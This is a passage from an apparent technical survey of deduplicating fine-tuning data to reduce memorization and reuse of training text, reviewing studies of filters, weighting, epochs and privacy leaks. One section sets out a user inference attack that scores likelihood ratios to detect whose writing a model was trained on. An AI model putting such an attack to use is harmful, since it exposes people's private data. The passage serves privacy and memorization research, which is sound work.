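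Another option is to use embeddings only to find candidate pairs and have a trained classifier identify the duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier for each benchmark on the judge's labels. A quarter of the test pairs were duplicates. The classifiers found 84% of the duplicates for CodeForces and 89% for MBPP, and about 97% to 98% of the pairs they flagged were duplicates. Precision would be lower where duplicates are rarer, and a classifier for programming problems would need retraining for other kinds of text.

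### A false match and a missed paraphrase

Suppose a fine-tuning corpus of patents contains this claim: "A method of controlling an insulin pump, comprising measuring the patient's blood glucose and raising the dose when the glucose exceeds a set level."

A second claim describes a different invention: "A method of controlling an insulin pump, comprising predicting the patient's blood glucose from recent meals and suspending delivery before the glucose falls too low." A web page about the first invention explains it in everyday words: "If a diabetic's sugar gets too high, the device on their belt gives them more of the hormone."

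An embedding model might give the two claims a similarity of 0.88, because they share a subject, a technical vocabulary and a legal form, and give the first claim and its paraphrase only 0.66. No threshold then produces the right result for both texts:

| Threshold | Second claim (distinct) | Web page (paraphrase) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Kept, correctly | Kept, wrongly |
| 0.80 | Deleted, wrongly | Kept, wrongly |
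| 0.60 | Deleted, wrongly | Deleted, correctly |

Mistakenly deleting the second claim removes an invention from the fine-tuning data, although it also removes one more repetition of "A method of controlling an insulin pump, comprising". Mistakenly keeping the web page should add little to verbatim reuse of the first claim, since Shilov and colleagues found that paraphrases contribute only a small fraction of what exact copies do. But it gives the model a second example of the idea, which could increase idea reuse.

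### Evidence that embedding-based deletion reduces reuse

No study appears to have measured text reuse after embedding-based deletion from fine-tuning data, so the claim that this method reduces reuse is an inference. Abbas and colleagues measured perplexity and accuracy. Armingaud and Besançon measured training time and performance on tasks such as recognising technical terms, using a type of model that does not write text. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) gives a lower chance of memorization as one reason for using SemDeDup on its training videos, but the only evidence it gives for this is the amount removed, about 30%. The 2023 study of GPT-2 selected similar documents using TF-IDF rather than embeddings.

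The indirect evidence is mixed. Kazdan and colleagues found that as models become more capable, texts with the same meaning have increasingly similar effects on their parameters, which suggests that deleting semantic duplicates may matter more for larger models. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half the murder mysteries in a reasoning benchmark called MuSR, which raised its accuracy on those mysteries from 66% to 88%. Fine-tuning on new stories built around the same clues raised it to between 86% and 88%. But accuracy rose just as much on the other half of the mysteries, so the model had probably learned how to solve such puzzles rather than what happened in particular stories.

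Borkar and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model on computer code, and it memorized 3.71% of the sequences. When they deleted the 10% of sequences that a classifier rated most likely to be memorized and repeated the fine-tuning, the rate fell to 1.86%. Deleting a random 10% gave 3.65%, so training on less data cannot explain the fall. But they chose sequences by predicted risk, not by similarity of meaning, and measured only memorization. A test of embedding-based deletion would need the same random control and would also have to measure how often the model paraphrases its training text or reuses its ideas.

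## Choosing what to delete and what deletion costs

A similarity filter lists pairs of similar examples, but practitioners have to decide what to delete. They can remove whole examples or only the repeated passages, define groups of duplicates narrowly or broadly, and keep one copy, several, or all of them at a lower weight. Each choice affects how much repetition remains and how much useful content is lost.

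### Whole examples or repeated passages

When two examples are similar throughout, the simplest option is to delete one. CuratorKIT, a data preparation library by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, does this and records each deleted example with the reason, so practitioners can check for mistakes.

Deleting whole examples works badly when they share only one passage. Suppose 300 clinic letters end with the same notice about missed appointments but otherwise differ. A similarity filter with a threshold low enough to flag these letters would also remove the text unique to each one. Deleting the notice from all but one letter removes the repetition and keeps everything else.

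However, deleting passages can leave texts full of gaps. Wang and colleagues delete repeated lines and sentences from pre-training data. To limit the gaps, they delete a run of neighbouring repeated segments only if it has at least 100 characters. Gaps can do more harm in instruction tuning, where the model learns from each response what a complete answer looks like. If a practitioner deletes the same closing warning from 299 of 300 answers about medication, the model learns that such answers usually end without one. A less drastic option is to keep the warning but exclude its tokens from the loss.

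### Chains of similar examples

If A resembles B and B resembles C, A may still not resemble C. The table shows six invented patient-leaflet sentences of ten words each, and the edit similarity of every pair. Each replaced word lowers the score by 0.1. Two sentences count as duplicates if they score at least 0.8.

| | Sentence | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Take one white tablet every morning with a little food. | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
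| B | Take one white tablet every evening with a little water. | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | Take two white tablets every evening with a little water. | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| D | Give two white tablets every evening with a little milk. | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| E | Do not drive until you know how it affects you. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| F | Do not cycle until you know how it affects you. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

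A greedy rule goes through the examples in order and deletes each one that resembles an example it has already kept. It keeps A and deletes B. It keeps C, whose similarity to A is only 0.6, and deletes D because D resembles C. It then keeps E and deletes F, which leaves A, C and E.

A connected-group rule links every pair that scores at least 0.8 and groups all examples that are linked directly or through other examples. A, B, C and D form one group, and E and F form another. Keeping the first example in each group leaves A and E. The rule deletes D even though D and A differ in half their words, and no remaining sentence mentions a dose of two tablets.

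The greedy rule's result depends on the order of the examples. If it starts with F and works backwards, it keeps F, D and B. The connected-group rule finds the same groups in any order. *SoftDedup* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes this rule as common practice for pre-training data.

The connected-group rule can fail badly when matches form long chains. *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026) tests the rule on database records, where the task is to find records that describe the same thing. Results are measured with F1, which combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1. The rule scored 1 on a small, clean dataset. On two others, it lowered F1 from 0.540 to 0.000 and from 0.667 to 0.002 because common values linked unrelated records into enormous groups. The problem also occurs in text. *Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval*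 (2017) reports four false groups of about 50 to 60 documents each in a collection with roughly 10,000 duplicate pairs. Fine-tuning data full of templates seems especially vulnerable, since a shared form can link documents about different things.

One solution is to limit how different the members of a group can be. *Deduplication in a massive clinical note dataset* (2017) uses one threshold for linking two notes and a second that every pair in a group must exceed. With a second threshold of 0.55, A, B and C could form a group, but D could not join because it scores 0.5 against A. A, D and E would then remain in the data.

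The similar examples that the greedy rule leaves in the data, such as A and C, contribute little to text reuse. A and C differ in four words out of ten, and Shilov and colleagues found that versions with half their tokens replaced added less than a fifth as much to memorization as an exact copy.

### Which copies to keep, and how many

After grouping similar examples, many programs keep one from each group at random. He et al. object that this ignores differences between the examples, such as the dose in the leaflets. For fine-tuning data, it makes more sense to keep the most accurate version, or one without personal details.

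Developers of pre-training corpora sometimes keep several copies on purpose. Wang and colleagues found that passages repeated only a few times were often ordinary paragraphs or quotations, while very frequent ones were mostly templates, adverts and legal notices. Long repeats were also more likely to be templates or copied text. For a passage of L characters that occurs C times, they therefore keep

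1 + (C · 0.97^(C − 1) − 1) · max(0, 1 − L/512)

copies, rounded up. A 100-character sentence that occurs four times keeps all four copies. One that occurs 33 times keeps 11, and one that occurs 200 times keeps a single copy, as does any repeated passage of 512 characters or more. The researchers designed this rule to improve task performance, and 11 copies could be far too many for a fine-tuning set meant to limit reuse.

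Another option is to keep every text but train on similar ones less often. He et al. use a simple model of four-word sequences to measure how common each document's wording is, and sample documents with the most common wording about a tenth as often as those with the rarest. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a Portuguese pre-training corpus that keeps only one document per group but stores a weight that grows with the size of the group, up to a cap, so that users can restore some of the original frequency.

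Instead of deleting nine of ten similar fine-tuning examples, a practitioner could keep all ten and give each a weight of one tenth. Suppose each example contributes 0.65 of an exact copy to the memorization of the others, as Shilov and colleagues found when a tenth of the tokens differed. Deleting nine leaves one example that counts as 1 copy per epoch. With weighting, each example counts as 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.65, or about 0.69 of a copy, assuming the effects scale with the weights. Weighting would thus slightly lower the highest memorization risk for any one example. The wording that all ten share gets one full exposure per epoch either way.

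### Copies times epochs

The number of times a model trains on a text, its exposures, equals the number of copies multiplied by the number of epochs. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, varied the copies and kept the epochs at three. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on 75,000 ordinary examples, plus texts that each led up to an email address or phone number. Afterwards they gave the models the preceding text and checked whether the output contained the address or number. For Gemma-2-2B, they also ran a test with the same 50 items at every level of repetition:

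| Copies | Exposures in three epochs | Share of items reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0% |
| 5 | 15 | 36% |
| 10 | 30 | 90% |
| 20 | 60 | 95% |
| 50 | 150 | 98% |

In this setting, deleting nine of ten exact copies would have cut reproduction from 90% to zero. However, the number of copies that leads to reproduction varies greatly between models. In the main experiment, LLaMA-3.2-1B reproduced 64.4% of items with ten copies, while Gemma-3-1B reproduced almost none with ten and 61.7% with 50.

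Longer training can undo the benefit of deletion. Practitioners may cause this by accident if they fix the number of training steps instead of the number of epochs, because the same number of steps covers a smaller dataset more times. For example, if a set of 10,000 examples contains 500 texts with ten copies each and 5,000 texts that occur once, deleting the extra copies leaves 5,500 examples, and the same number of steps then runs for about 1.8 times as many epochs.

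| Training | Exposures of each duplicated text | Exposures of each unique text |
|---|---|---|
| Before deletion, 3 epochs | 30 | 3 |
| After deletion, 3 epochs | 3 | 3 |
| After deletion, same number of steps (5.5 epochs) | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| After deletion, 30 epochs | 30 | 30 |

With the number of steps fixed, the model still sees the duplicated texts less often after deletion, but it sees the unique ones almost twice as often. If the original set had instead contained 5,000 texts with two copies each, deletion would halve it and raise the number of epochs from three to six, so the model would still see every text six times. In general, with a fixed number of steps, deletion reduces how often the model sees a text only if that text had more copies than the factor by which the dataset shrank.

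The same number of exposures may not always have exactly the same effect, but enough epochs can make a model memorize texts that occur only once. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models on worked solutions and other long answers. After each run, they measured how often the model's most likely next token matched the training text, given the text before it. For Olmo3-7B, the share was 92.2% after eight epochs, 98.0% after 16 and 100% after 32. At 98%, the chance of getting 50 tokens in a row right is about 36% if errors are independent. At 100%, greedy decoding would reproduce the whole answer from its prompt. The share depended mainly on the number of epochs, whether the model trained on 200 examples or 3,200.

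Overfitting, where further training makes a model worse at predicting new text, may come much later. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that models could be trained on the same fine-tuning data up to 64 times before overfitting began.

### What the deleted examples contained

The most obvious drawback of deletion is lost facts, because a near-duplicate can be the only text that states a different dose, deadline or price. If a sentence appears in the remaining data only with "one tablet", the model may also be more likely to write "one" where "two" is correct.

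Deletion also changes how often each kind of response appears in the data, and a language model's training loss is lowest when its probabilities match those frequencies. Suppose a shop has 90 nearly identical replies that grant a refund and ten differently worded replies that refuse one. After deletion, one reply grants a refund and ten refuse, so the share of refunds falls from 90% to 9%. Weighting each remaining reply by the number of similar replies it represents would correct this, but it would also restore much of the repetition.

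Users sometimes want repetition. A hospital may need the same safety advice in every discharge letter, and a law firm may need a contract clause to keep its exact wording. Deleting most copies of such text would make the model less reliable at reproducing it. It is simpler to keep the repeated text in the training data and exempt it when measuring reuse, or to leave it out of training and have a separate program insert it.

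There is weak evidence that losing variety does more lasting harm than repetition. Zou, Wang and colleagues (*Benchmark Shadows*, 2026) pre-trained one model for half the run on a tenth of the usual examples, repeated ten times, and another on examples rewritten in more common words and standard forms. Both models then trained on ordinary data. The researchers measured the share of weight matrices with a statistical pattern they associate with healthy training, which was 81.3% after repetition, 77.2% after rewriting and 78.6% for a model trained only on ordinary data. These differences are small, and the share does not directly measure task performance.

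### Effects on task performance

The most direct test is in *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions and worked answers. It compared keeping all the questions, removing exact duplicates and removing questions with similar wording. For each option, another model wrote one, four or 16 answers per question. Every dataset contained 31,600 examples. The table gives average scores on eight tests of mathematics, programming and science after training on science questions.

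| Answers per question | No deduplication | Exact duplicates removed | Similar questions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.5 | 35.0 | 34.2 |
| 4 | 35.8 | 35.8 | 34.9 |
| 16 | 35.7 | 36.2 | 36.1 |

The standard errors are 0.3 to 0.5, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Removing similar questions seems to have lowered the score slightly with one answer per question, but not with 16. The researchers saw no clear trend. For their final dataset, they removed exact duplicates from the mathematics and science questions but not from the programming ones, and used 16 answers per question for all three subjects.

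Kopiczko and colleagues found that repeating training examples could help a great deal. They kept training at 51,200 steps, varied how many different examples the model saw, and measured its average accuracy on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions.

| Epochs | Different examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 29.1% |
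| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 12.4% |

Part of the gain came from the model learning to finish its answers. Olmo3-7B completed only 24% of them after one epoch, compared with 89% after 32. The training schedule with the best task score can also produce extensive memorization. Qwen3-4B did best after eight epochs, when it already predicted 96.1% of the training tokens correctly. The experiment does not show that accidental duplicates are useful, because the model saw every example equally often.

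Repetition seems more harmful in experiments that continue a model's pre-training on specialised text. *Primus* (2025), which describes data for cybersecurity models, reports that deduplication cut 1.21 billion tokens to 0.23 billion. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did significantly better on cybersecurity questions after two epochs on the deduplicated data than after two epochs on a random sample of the same size from the original data. But Armingaud and Besançon saw no additional gain when they pruned their deduplicated manufacturing corpus further.

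Results from ordinary pre-training favour moderate deletion. Wang and colleagues trained models on 295 billion tokens from each version of a web corpus. The average score on eight tests was 51.89 without deduplication and 51.51 after they removed similar documents. Also removing repeated passages raised the score to 52.14 when they kept one copy of each and 52.90 when they used their formula. In a study by He and colleagues, models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens averaged 36.78% accuracy without further deduplication, 37.38% with deletion and 38.55% with weighting.

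All of these deduplication tests replaced the deleted text with other text or compared datasets of equal size. Practitioners with a small private collection usually have no replacement text, so they may lose more from deletion than these results suggest.

Leaving repetition in the data can also reduce quality, at least in pre-training. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) devoted 10% of the training tokens to repeated documents and varied how often each one occurred. A moderate number of repeats did the most damage. For a model with 344 million parameters, the worst case was a pool of about 4.5 million tokens repeated around 155 times. That model predicted new text only as well as one trained without repetition on 67% of the compute. The researchers suggest that models fit the repeated documents and learn less about patterns that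 apply to new text.

The most harmful number of repeats was about 1,400 for a model a tenth of that size, so it took less repetition to harm larger models. Kazdan and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they pre-trained models on limited pools of documents. The shortage of unique text barely affected their smallest models, but the harm grew rapidly with model size.

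## What happened to reuse when similar examples were removed

In 2023, Jooyoung Lee and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on COVID-19 papers with and without the most similar ones. Removing those papers reduced the share of outputs that reused the collection's text from 11% to 8% under top-k sampling. The proposal to delete similar examples is based on this result and a related experiment that removed documents resembling GPT-2's pre-training data. Both experiments used the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, with 124 million parameters, so they can't show how much text current models reuse.

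### Three corpora with different rates of reuse

The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-2 separately on 250,000 abstracts from the preprint server arXiv, 277,947 patent claims and 200,000 papers from Cord-19. Most of the papers were too long for the model, so the researchers kept only the first five paragraphs, starting from the introduction. Each fine-tuned model then generated 10,000 documents with each of three decoding methods: sampling at temperature 1, top-k sampling with k = 40, and top-p sampling with p = 0.8.

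Under top-k sampling, the detector found 1,079 cases where the Cord-19 model reused fine-tuning text, two for the patent model and none for the abstract model. The Cord-19 papers also resembled one another much more than the patents or the abstracts did. This is consistent with similar documents causing reuse, but three corpora are too few to establish it. Introductions to COVID-19 papers tend to repeat the same facts about symptoms and risk groups, so a model can match one of them without having memorized any of them. To isolate the effect of similarity, the researchers varied it within a single corpus.

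### Removing similar papers

The researchers compared the 200,000 papers by TF-IDF and removed 11,120 that had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to another paper. The paper does not specify whether they kept one paper from each similar group. They fine-tuned one model on the remaining 188,880 papers and another on the same number drawn at random from the full set, each for about 42,390 steps.

Both sets were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the result. A random set of that size would contain about 10,500 of the 11,120 similar papers. The comparison is therefore between a corpus in which about 6% of the papers are highly similar to others and a corpus without them.

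Each model wrote 5,000 documents per decoding method. The table shows how many reused fine-tuning text, first for the random set and then for the filtered set.

| Decoding | Verbatim | Paraphrase | Idea | Total | Change in total | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 15 → 10 | 64 → 49 | 22 → 25 | 101 → 84 | −17% | 0.207 |
| Top-k | 11 → 11 | 301 → 203 | 238 → 184 | 550 → 398 | −28% | below 0.00001 |
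| Top-p | 21 → 11 | 190 → 153 | 111 → 94 | 322 → 258 | −20% | 0.006 |

(The totals add up the three kinds, so a document with two kinds of reuse may count twice.)

A 20% to 28% drop in reuse is large for a filter that removed less than 6% of the papers. Most of the drop came from paraphrases, which fell by a third under top-k sampling. Idea reuse fell by 23% under top-k sampling and by 15% under top-p sampling, but rose slightly at temperature 1. The counts of idea reuse are the least reliable, because the detector misses more than half of all cases and wrongly flags many passages. The overall change in reuse at temperature 1 was not statistically significant.

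Verbatim reuse was too rare to show whether removing similar examples reduced it. With 11 cases in each set, the true rate could have halved or doubled. However, the experiments with planted near-duplicates suggest that verbatim reuse should have fallen the most.

The choice of filter may be one reason why removing similar examples did not clearly reduce reuse. When Lee and colleagues inspected the cases of verbatim reuse, most were strings that occur often in the corpus, such as the BMJ licence statement. A filter that compares whole papers can leave such passages in place, so deleting repeated passages with a suffix array would have been a better test for verbatim reuse.

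The researchers say they removed "syntactically or semantically similar instances", but neither of their filters used embeddings. One used TF-IDF, and the other measured how predictable a text is. The experiment therefore tests the effect of removing papers with similar vocabulary rather than similar meaning. The removed papers may include independent work on the same narrow subject.

### Removing documents that resemble the pre-training data

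A fine-tuned model can also reuse text from its pre-training. Under top-k sampling, about 1.4% of the documents GPT-2 generated before fine-tuning reused web pages from OpenWebText, the public recreation of its training data. After fine-tuning on patents, 3.3% did. Verbatim reuse disappeared, but paraphrase reuse rose from 32 to 171 documents in 10,000 and idea reuse from 38 to 161. Lee and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning reinforces pre-training text when the pre-training and fine-tuning data are similar.

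Comparing every fine-tuning document with millions of web pages would have taken too much computation, so the researchers instead took low perplexity under the original GPT-2 as a sign that a document resembles the pre-training data. The patents had the lowest perplexity, followed by the Cord-19 papers and then the abstracts. The model fine-tuned on patents had the highest rate of pre-training reuse, followed by the Cord-19 model and then the abstracts model.

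For the patents and the Cord-19 papers, they then removed the 30% of documents with the lowest perplexity. For each corpus, they compared a model trained on the remaining documents with one trained on the same number of documents chosen without regard to perplexity. The patent models trained on 189,000 documents for 22,000 steps, and the Cord-19 models on 140,000 documents for 40,850 steps. The table gives the number of documents, out of 5,000, that reused pre-training text without and with the filter. The percentages are recalculated from the counts.

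| Model | Decoding | Verbatim | Paraphrase | Idea | Total | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent | Temperature | 0 → 0 | 26 → 11 | 11 → 9 | 37 → 20 | 0.74% → 0.40% |
| Patent | Top-k | 0 → 0 | 109 → 79 | 109 → 54 | 218 → 133 | 4.36% → 2.66% |
| Patent | Top-p | 0 → 0 | 66 → 41 | 59 → 27 | 125 → 68 | 2.50% → 1.36% |
| Cord-19 | Temperature | 0 → 0 | 7 → 4 | 6 → 1 | 13 → 5 | 0.26% → 0.10% |
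| Cord-19 | Top-k | 0 → 0 | 67 → 56 | 106 → 36 | 173 → 92 | 3.46% → 1.84% |
| Cord-19 | Top-p | 5 → 0 | 54 → 35 | 59 → 25 | 118 → 60 | 2.36% → 1.20% |

The paper contains two errors in these figures, but neither changes the conclusion. It gives 106 documents as 1.12% of 5,000 instead of 2.12%. For the filtered patent model under top-p sampling, the significance test uses 86 documents, but the separate counts add up to 68. Using 68 lowers the p-value from 0.007 to about 0.00003. All the differences in totals are statistically significant except for the Cord-19 model at temperature 1.

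Reuse fell by 39% to 62%, more than in the first experiment, but the filter also removed a much larger share of the data. The reason for the drop is less clear. Formulaic text is easy to predict even if it resembles nothing in the pre-training data, because a model can pick up the pattern from earlier in the document. The filter may therefore have removed repetitive patents and standard notices as well as text resembling web pages.

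The patent results also raise doubts about what the detector was counting. In the original comparison, it matched the model's top-k output to OpenWebText 332 times but to the patents used for fine-tuning only twice. OpenWebText is many times larger, so a typical patent sentence is far more likely to match something there by coincidence. In one match shown in the paper, the model wrote a claim about a circuit with a "digital compensator", while the web page quoted an Apple patent on a touch-sensitive panel.

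### Differences between training runs

Lee and colleagues used Pearson's chi-squared test, which estimates how often two models with the same true rate of reuse would differ by at least the observed amount when each writes only 5,000 documents. The tiny p-value for top-k sampling is strong evidence that the two models' true rates of reuse differed. It does not show that the filter caused the difference, because the researchers trained only one model per condition, and two models trained on the same data can also differ if they see it in a different order. At the speed they report, each run in the first experiment would have taken about 21 hours.

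How much weight the result deserves depends on how much reuse varies between runs. If the filter has no effect and the top-k rate has a standard deviation of half a percentage point between runs, a fall of three points will occur about once in 2,000 comparisons. If the standard deviation is two points, it will occur about once in seven.

The paper does not check how much reuse varies between runs, but the researchers' original models allow a rough check. These models had no filter and trained on somewhat more data than the comparison models. If reuse varies little, the two unfiltered models in each row should have similar rates. The table gives all three kinds of reuse as a percentage of outputs.

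| Text reused | Decoding | Original model, unfiltered | Comparison model, unfiltered | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cord-19 papers | Temperature | 1.75 | 2.02 | 1.68 |
| Cord-19 papers | Top-k | 10.79 | 11.00 | 7.96 |
| Cord-19 papers | Top-p | 6.88 | 6.44 | 5.16 |
| Pre-training text, Cord-19 models | Temperature | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Pre-training text, Cord-19 models | Top-k | 2.01 | 3.46 | 1.84 |
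| Pre-training text, Cord-19 models | Top-p | 1.38 | 2.36 | 1.20 |
| Pre-training text, patent models | Temperature | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Pre-training text, patent models | Top-k | 3.32 | 4.36 | 2.66 |
| Pre-training text, patent models | Top-p | 2.24 | 2.50 | 1.36 |

Under top-k and top-p sampling, the two unfiltered models reused the Cord-19 papers at similar rates, and the filtered model reused them clearly less. This makes it more likely that the filter caused the fall, although two runs can agree by luck. For verbatim reuse under top-k sampling, the two unfiltered models differed by a factor of two, with 0.46% in the original model and 0.22% in the comparison model. The unchanged count of 11 is therefore almost no evidence about the filter's effect.

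The perplexity experiment does less well on this check. Under top-k sampling, the two unfiltered Cord-19 models differed in their reuse of pre-training text by 1.45 percentage points, almost as much as the 1.62 points between the comparison model and the filtered one. The original model reused only slightly more than the filtered model. The original model had trained on 200,000 papers instead of 140,000, which may explain part of the gap between the unfiltered models, but chance differences between runs could account for much of the apparent effect of filtering. The patent results look somewhat better, especially under top-p sampling.

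More recent work suggests that some measures of memorization vary little when random examples are removed. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 1.5B on five datasets, both on the full data and with a random 10% removed. The share of memorized sequences changed by 7% or less, far below the 28% fall in the Cord-19 experiment. However, they used a larger model and tested whether it completed up to a million sequences exactly. The paraphrasing detected in GPT-2 small's output may vary more.

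Even if the filter caused the fall, the model may not have memorized less. The study does not specify which papers the detector searched. If it searched each model's own fine-tuning data, a stock sentence about COVID-19 symptoms would have matched fewer papers after filtering, and measured reuse would have fallen even if the model had written the same text. Searching all 200,000 papers for both models would avoid this problem.

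The filtered model might also have written worse text, which would match any source less. Lee and colleagues don't report the filtered models' loss or any other measure of their quality, so the experiment can't rule this out or show whether deletion preserves performance.

### How long the models trained

The Cord-19 models in the first experiment trained for 42,390 steps with a batch size of 1. A step did not correspond to a paper, so these figures don't show that each model saw fewer than a quarter of its 188,880 papers. Lee and colleagues used gpt-2-simple, a software package based on fine-tuning code by Neil Shepperd. *GPT-2 Neural Network Poetry*, a 2019 tutorial, uses Shepperd's code to encode a whole corpus as one file and train on it as a continuous stream, so a single step can include the end of one document and the beginning of the next.

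If each step filled GPT-2's window of 1,024 tokens, the run covered about 43 million tokens. The researchers set aside a fifth of the data for validation, leaving about 151,000 papers, so the run covered roughly 290 tokens per paper. Five paragraphs of a scientific paper are usually longer than that, so the model probably trained for less than one epoch.

The losses are compatible with this estimate. The original Cord-19 model, which trained for 44,000 steps, had a loss of 2.60 on its training data and 2.68 on its validation data, so it had barely begun to overfit. It still reused its training text far more than the abstract model did, even though the abstract model had a larger gap between its training loss (2.48) and validation loss (2.83). Randomly splitting a repetitive corpus puts similar papers in both the training and validation sets, which can make the validation loss lower than it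 would be on new text. A small gap between the losses is therefore weak evidence that a model will not reuse its training data.

The 28% reduction probably overstates what a practitioner would get from deletion in a longer run, because training lasted less than one epoch. In that time, similar papers are almost the only way for a model to see the same wording repeatedly. In a longer run, it would also see each remaining paper several times, and the steep early rise in memorization that Slack and Al Moubayed found took place over several epochs.

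### Later tests of deduplication in fine-tuning

No published study appears to have repeated the Cord-19 experiment on a newer model. Researchers have tested other kinds of deduplication in fine-tuning, but they removed different things and measured different outcomes.

#### Repeated email addresses

*Randomized Masked Finetuning* (Joshi and Smith, 2025) is a study of how to stop a model from revealing email addresses. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, for three epochs on 10,000 Enron emails. The emails contained 24,480 different addresses, and the most common one occurred 879 times. The researchers compared ordinary fine-tuning with two ways of reducing this repetition.

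The deduplication method removed headers that contained a repeated address but kept the rest of the email, so it was much narrower than deleting similar examples. The other method, randomized masking, kept the first occurrence of each address and replaced every later one with an invented address that shared one part with the original. For example, kay.mann@enron.com might become bob.mann@yahoo.org.

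The researchers gave the models 16,000 openings of ordinary web text and searched the output for addresses from the original emails. They did this at 30 points during training and averaged the results. They measured perplexity on 100 held-out Enron emails.

| Training data | Share of addresses revealed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original emails | 0.308% | 6.43 |
| Repeated headers removed | 0.084% | 7.96 |
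| Repeated addresses masked | 0.049% | 6.80 |

The shares correspond to about 75, 21 and 12 addresses. Removing headers therefore prevented most of the leaks, but masking prevented more, possibly because it replaced repeated addresses wherever they occurred, whereas removing headers left those in the body of a message.

Removing headers also raised perplexity by 24%, compared with 6% for masking. Part of this increase is probably due to the test, because a model that rarely saw headers in training will predict them badly in the held-out emails. On Wikipedia text, the model trained without repeated headers had a perplexity of 532, compared with 605 for the ordinary fine-tuned model, although both figures are very poor. Joshi and Smith repeated the experiment with GPT-Neo 1.3B. Masking again reduced leaks by about 80% and raised perplexity less than removing headers did. They don't report a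 leak rate for removing headers with that model.

Masking works for email addresses because they have a standard form and plausible substitutes are easy to invent. To do the same to a paragraph, a program would have to reword it without damaging the meaning, and the resulting near-duplicate could still help the model memorize the original.

#### Repeated news articles

In an earlier study, *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023) tested exact duplicates. They asked whether an attacker could discover that a company had fine-tuned a model on a particular person's writing. The attacker has some texts by that person, but not necessarily any from the training data. The attacker divides each text's probability under the fine-tuned model by its probability under the original model, then averages the logarithms of these ratios. A high average suggests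 that the model trained on other texts by the same person.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-Neo 125M on CC News, a collection of news articles, and treated each website as a "user". About 11% of the articles had an exact duplicate from the same site. Removing these duplicates lowered the attack's AUC from 0.657 to 0.591, reducing its advantage over chance by about two fifths.

Some of that reduction may have come from having fewer articles per site rather than fewer repeated articles. In a separate test with artificial users, limiting each user to five documents instead of 100 reduced the AUC from 0.77 to almost chance. The attack also succeeded without duplicates. The team had already removed them from the Enron emails, where the AUC was still 0.88. Only 136 people had sent those emails, and many had recognisable signatures.

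The researchers also tested the effect of a small amount of repetition by inserting one short phrase into every document by an artificial user. A five-token phrase raised the AUC from 0.63 to 0.69 in the news data, and a ten-token phrase raised it from 0.56 to 0.65 in a collection of Reddit comments. Neither a similarity filter for whole documents nor a search for repeated passages of at least 50 tokens would remove an email signature that short.

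The next table lists these results alongside those from the Cord-19 experiment. The effects cannot be ranked, because a percentage of outputs, a percentage of addresses and an AUC measure different things.

| Study | Model | What the researchers removed | Measure | Without removal | With removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | 11,120 papers with TF-IDF similarity above 0.8 | Outputs with reuse, top-k sampling | 11.0% | 8.0% |
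| Kandpal and colleagues | GPT-Neo, 125 million | Exact duplicates from the same news site | AUC for detecting a site's articles | 0.657 | 0.591 |
| Joshi and Smith | GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion | Headers with repeated email addresses | Addresses revealed | 0.308% | 0.084% |

All three found an improvement, which supports the idea that repetition in fine-tuning data does harm. But only the Cord-19 experiment both removed similar examples and counted paraphrases and reused ideas, so the evidence that removing similar examples reduces these forms of reuse still comes from a single pair of GPT-2 models.

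#### Newer models

Some later work used the same three categories of reuse without changing the training data. In *FOCUS*, Lan, Fang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B, GPT-2 large and T5 large on 282,332 sentences from papers about language processing. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, gave the models' output similarity scores of 12%, 5% and 6%, respectively. Turnitin also checks sources outside the fine-tuning data, so some matches may come from those.

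Lan and colleagues tried to reduce copying by changing how the models choose each token. Their program runs the model once with its usual prompt and once with an added prompt that describes the text as copied, reworded or condensed. It then lowers the probability of any token that is more likely with the added prompt. The Turnitin scores fell to 4%, 2% and 3%. The study shows that a larger model can still produce unoriginal text after fine-tuning, but it doesn't test whether deleting similar sentences would have helped.

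Borkar and colleagues provide the best recent evidence on similarity itself. They compared memorized sequences with unmemorized ones that were equally easy for the base model to predict and learn, counting how often the eight-token runs in each sequence's ending occurred elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. In one group of chatbot conversations, the median count was about 5,100 for sequences that Pythia-1.4B memorized and 105 for those it did not. They also found large differences in mathematical text and computer code, and similar results for Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Llama-3.2 1B.

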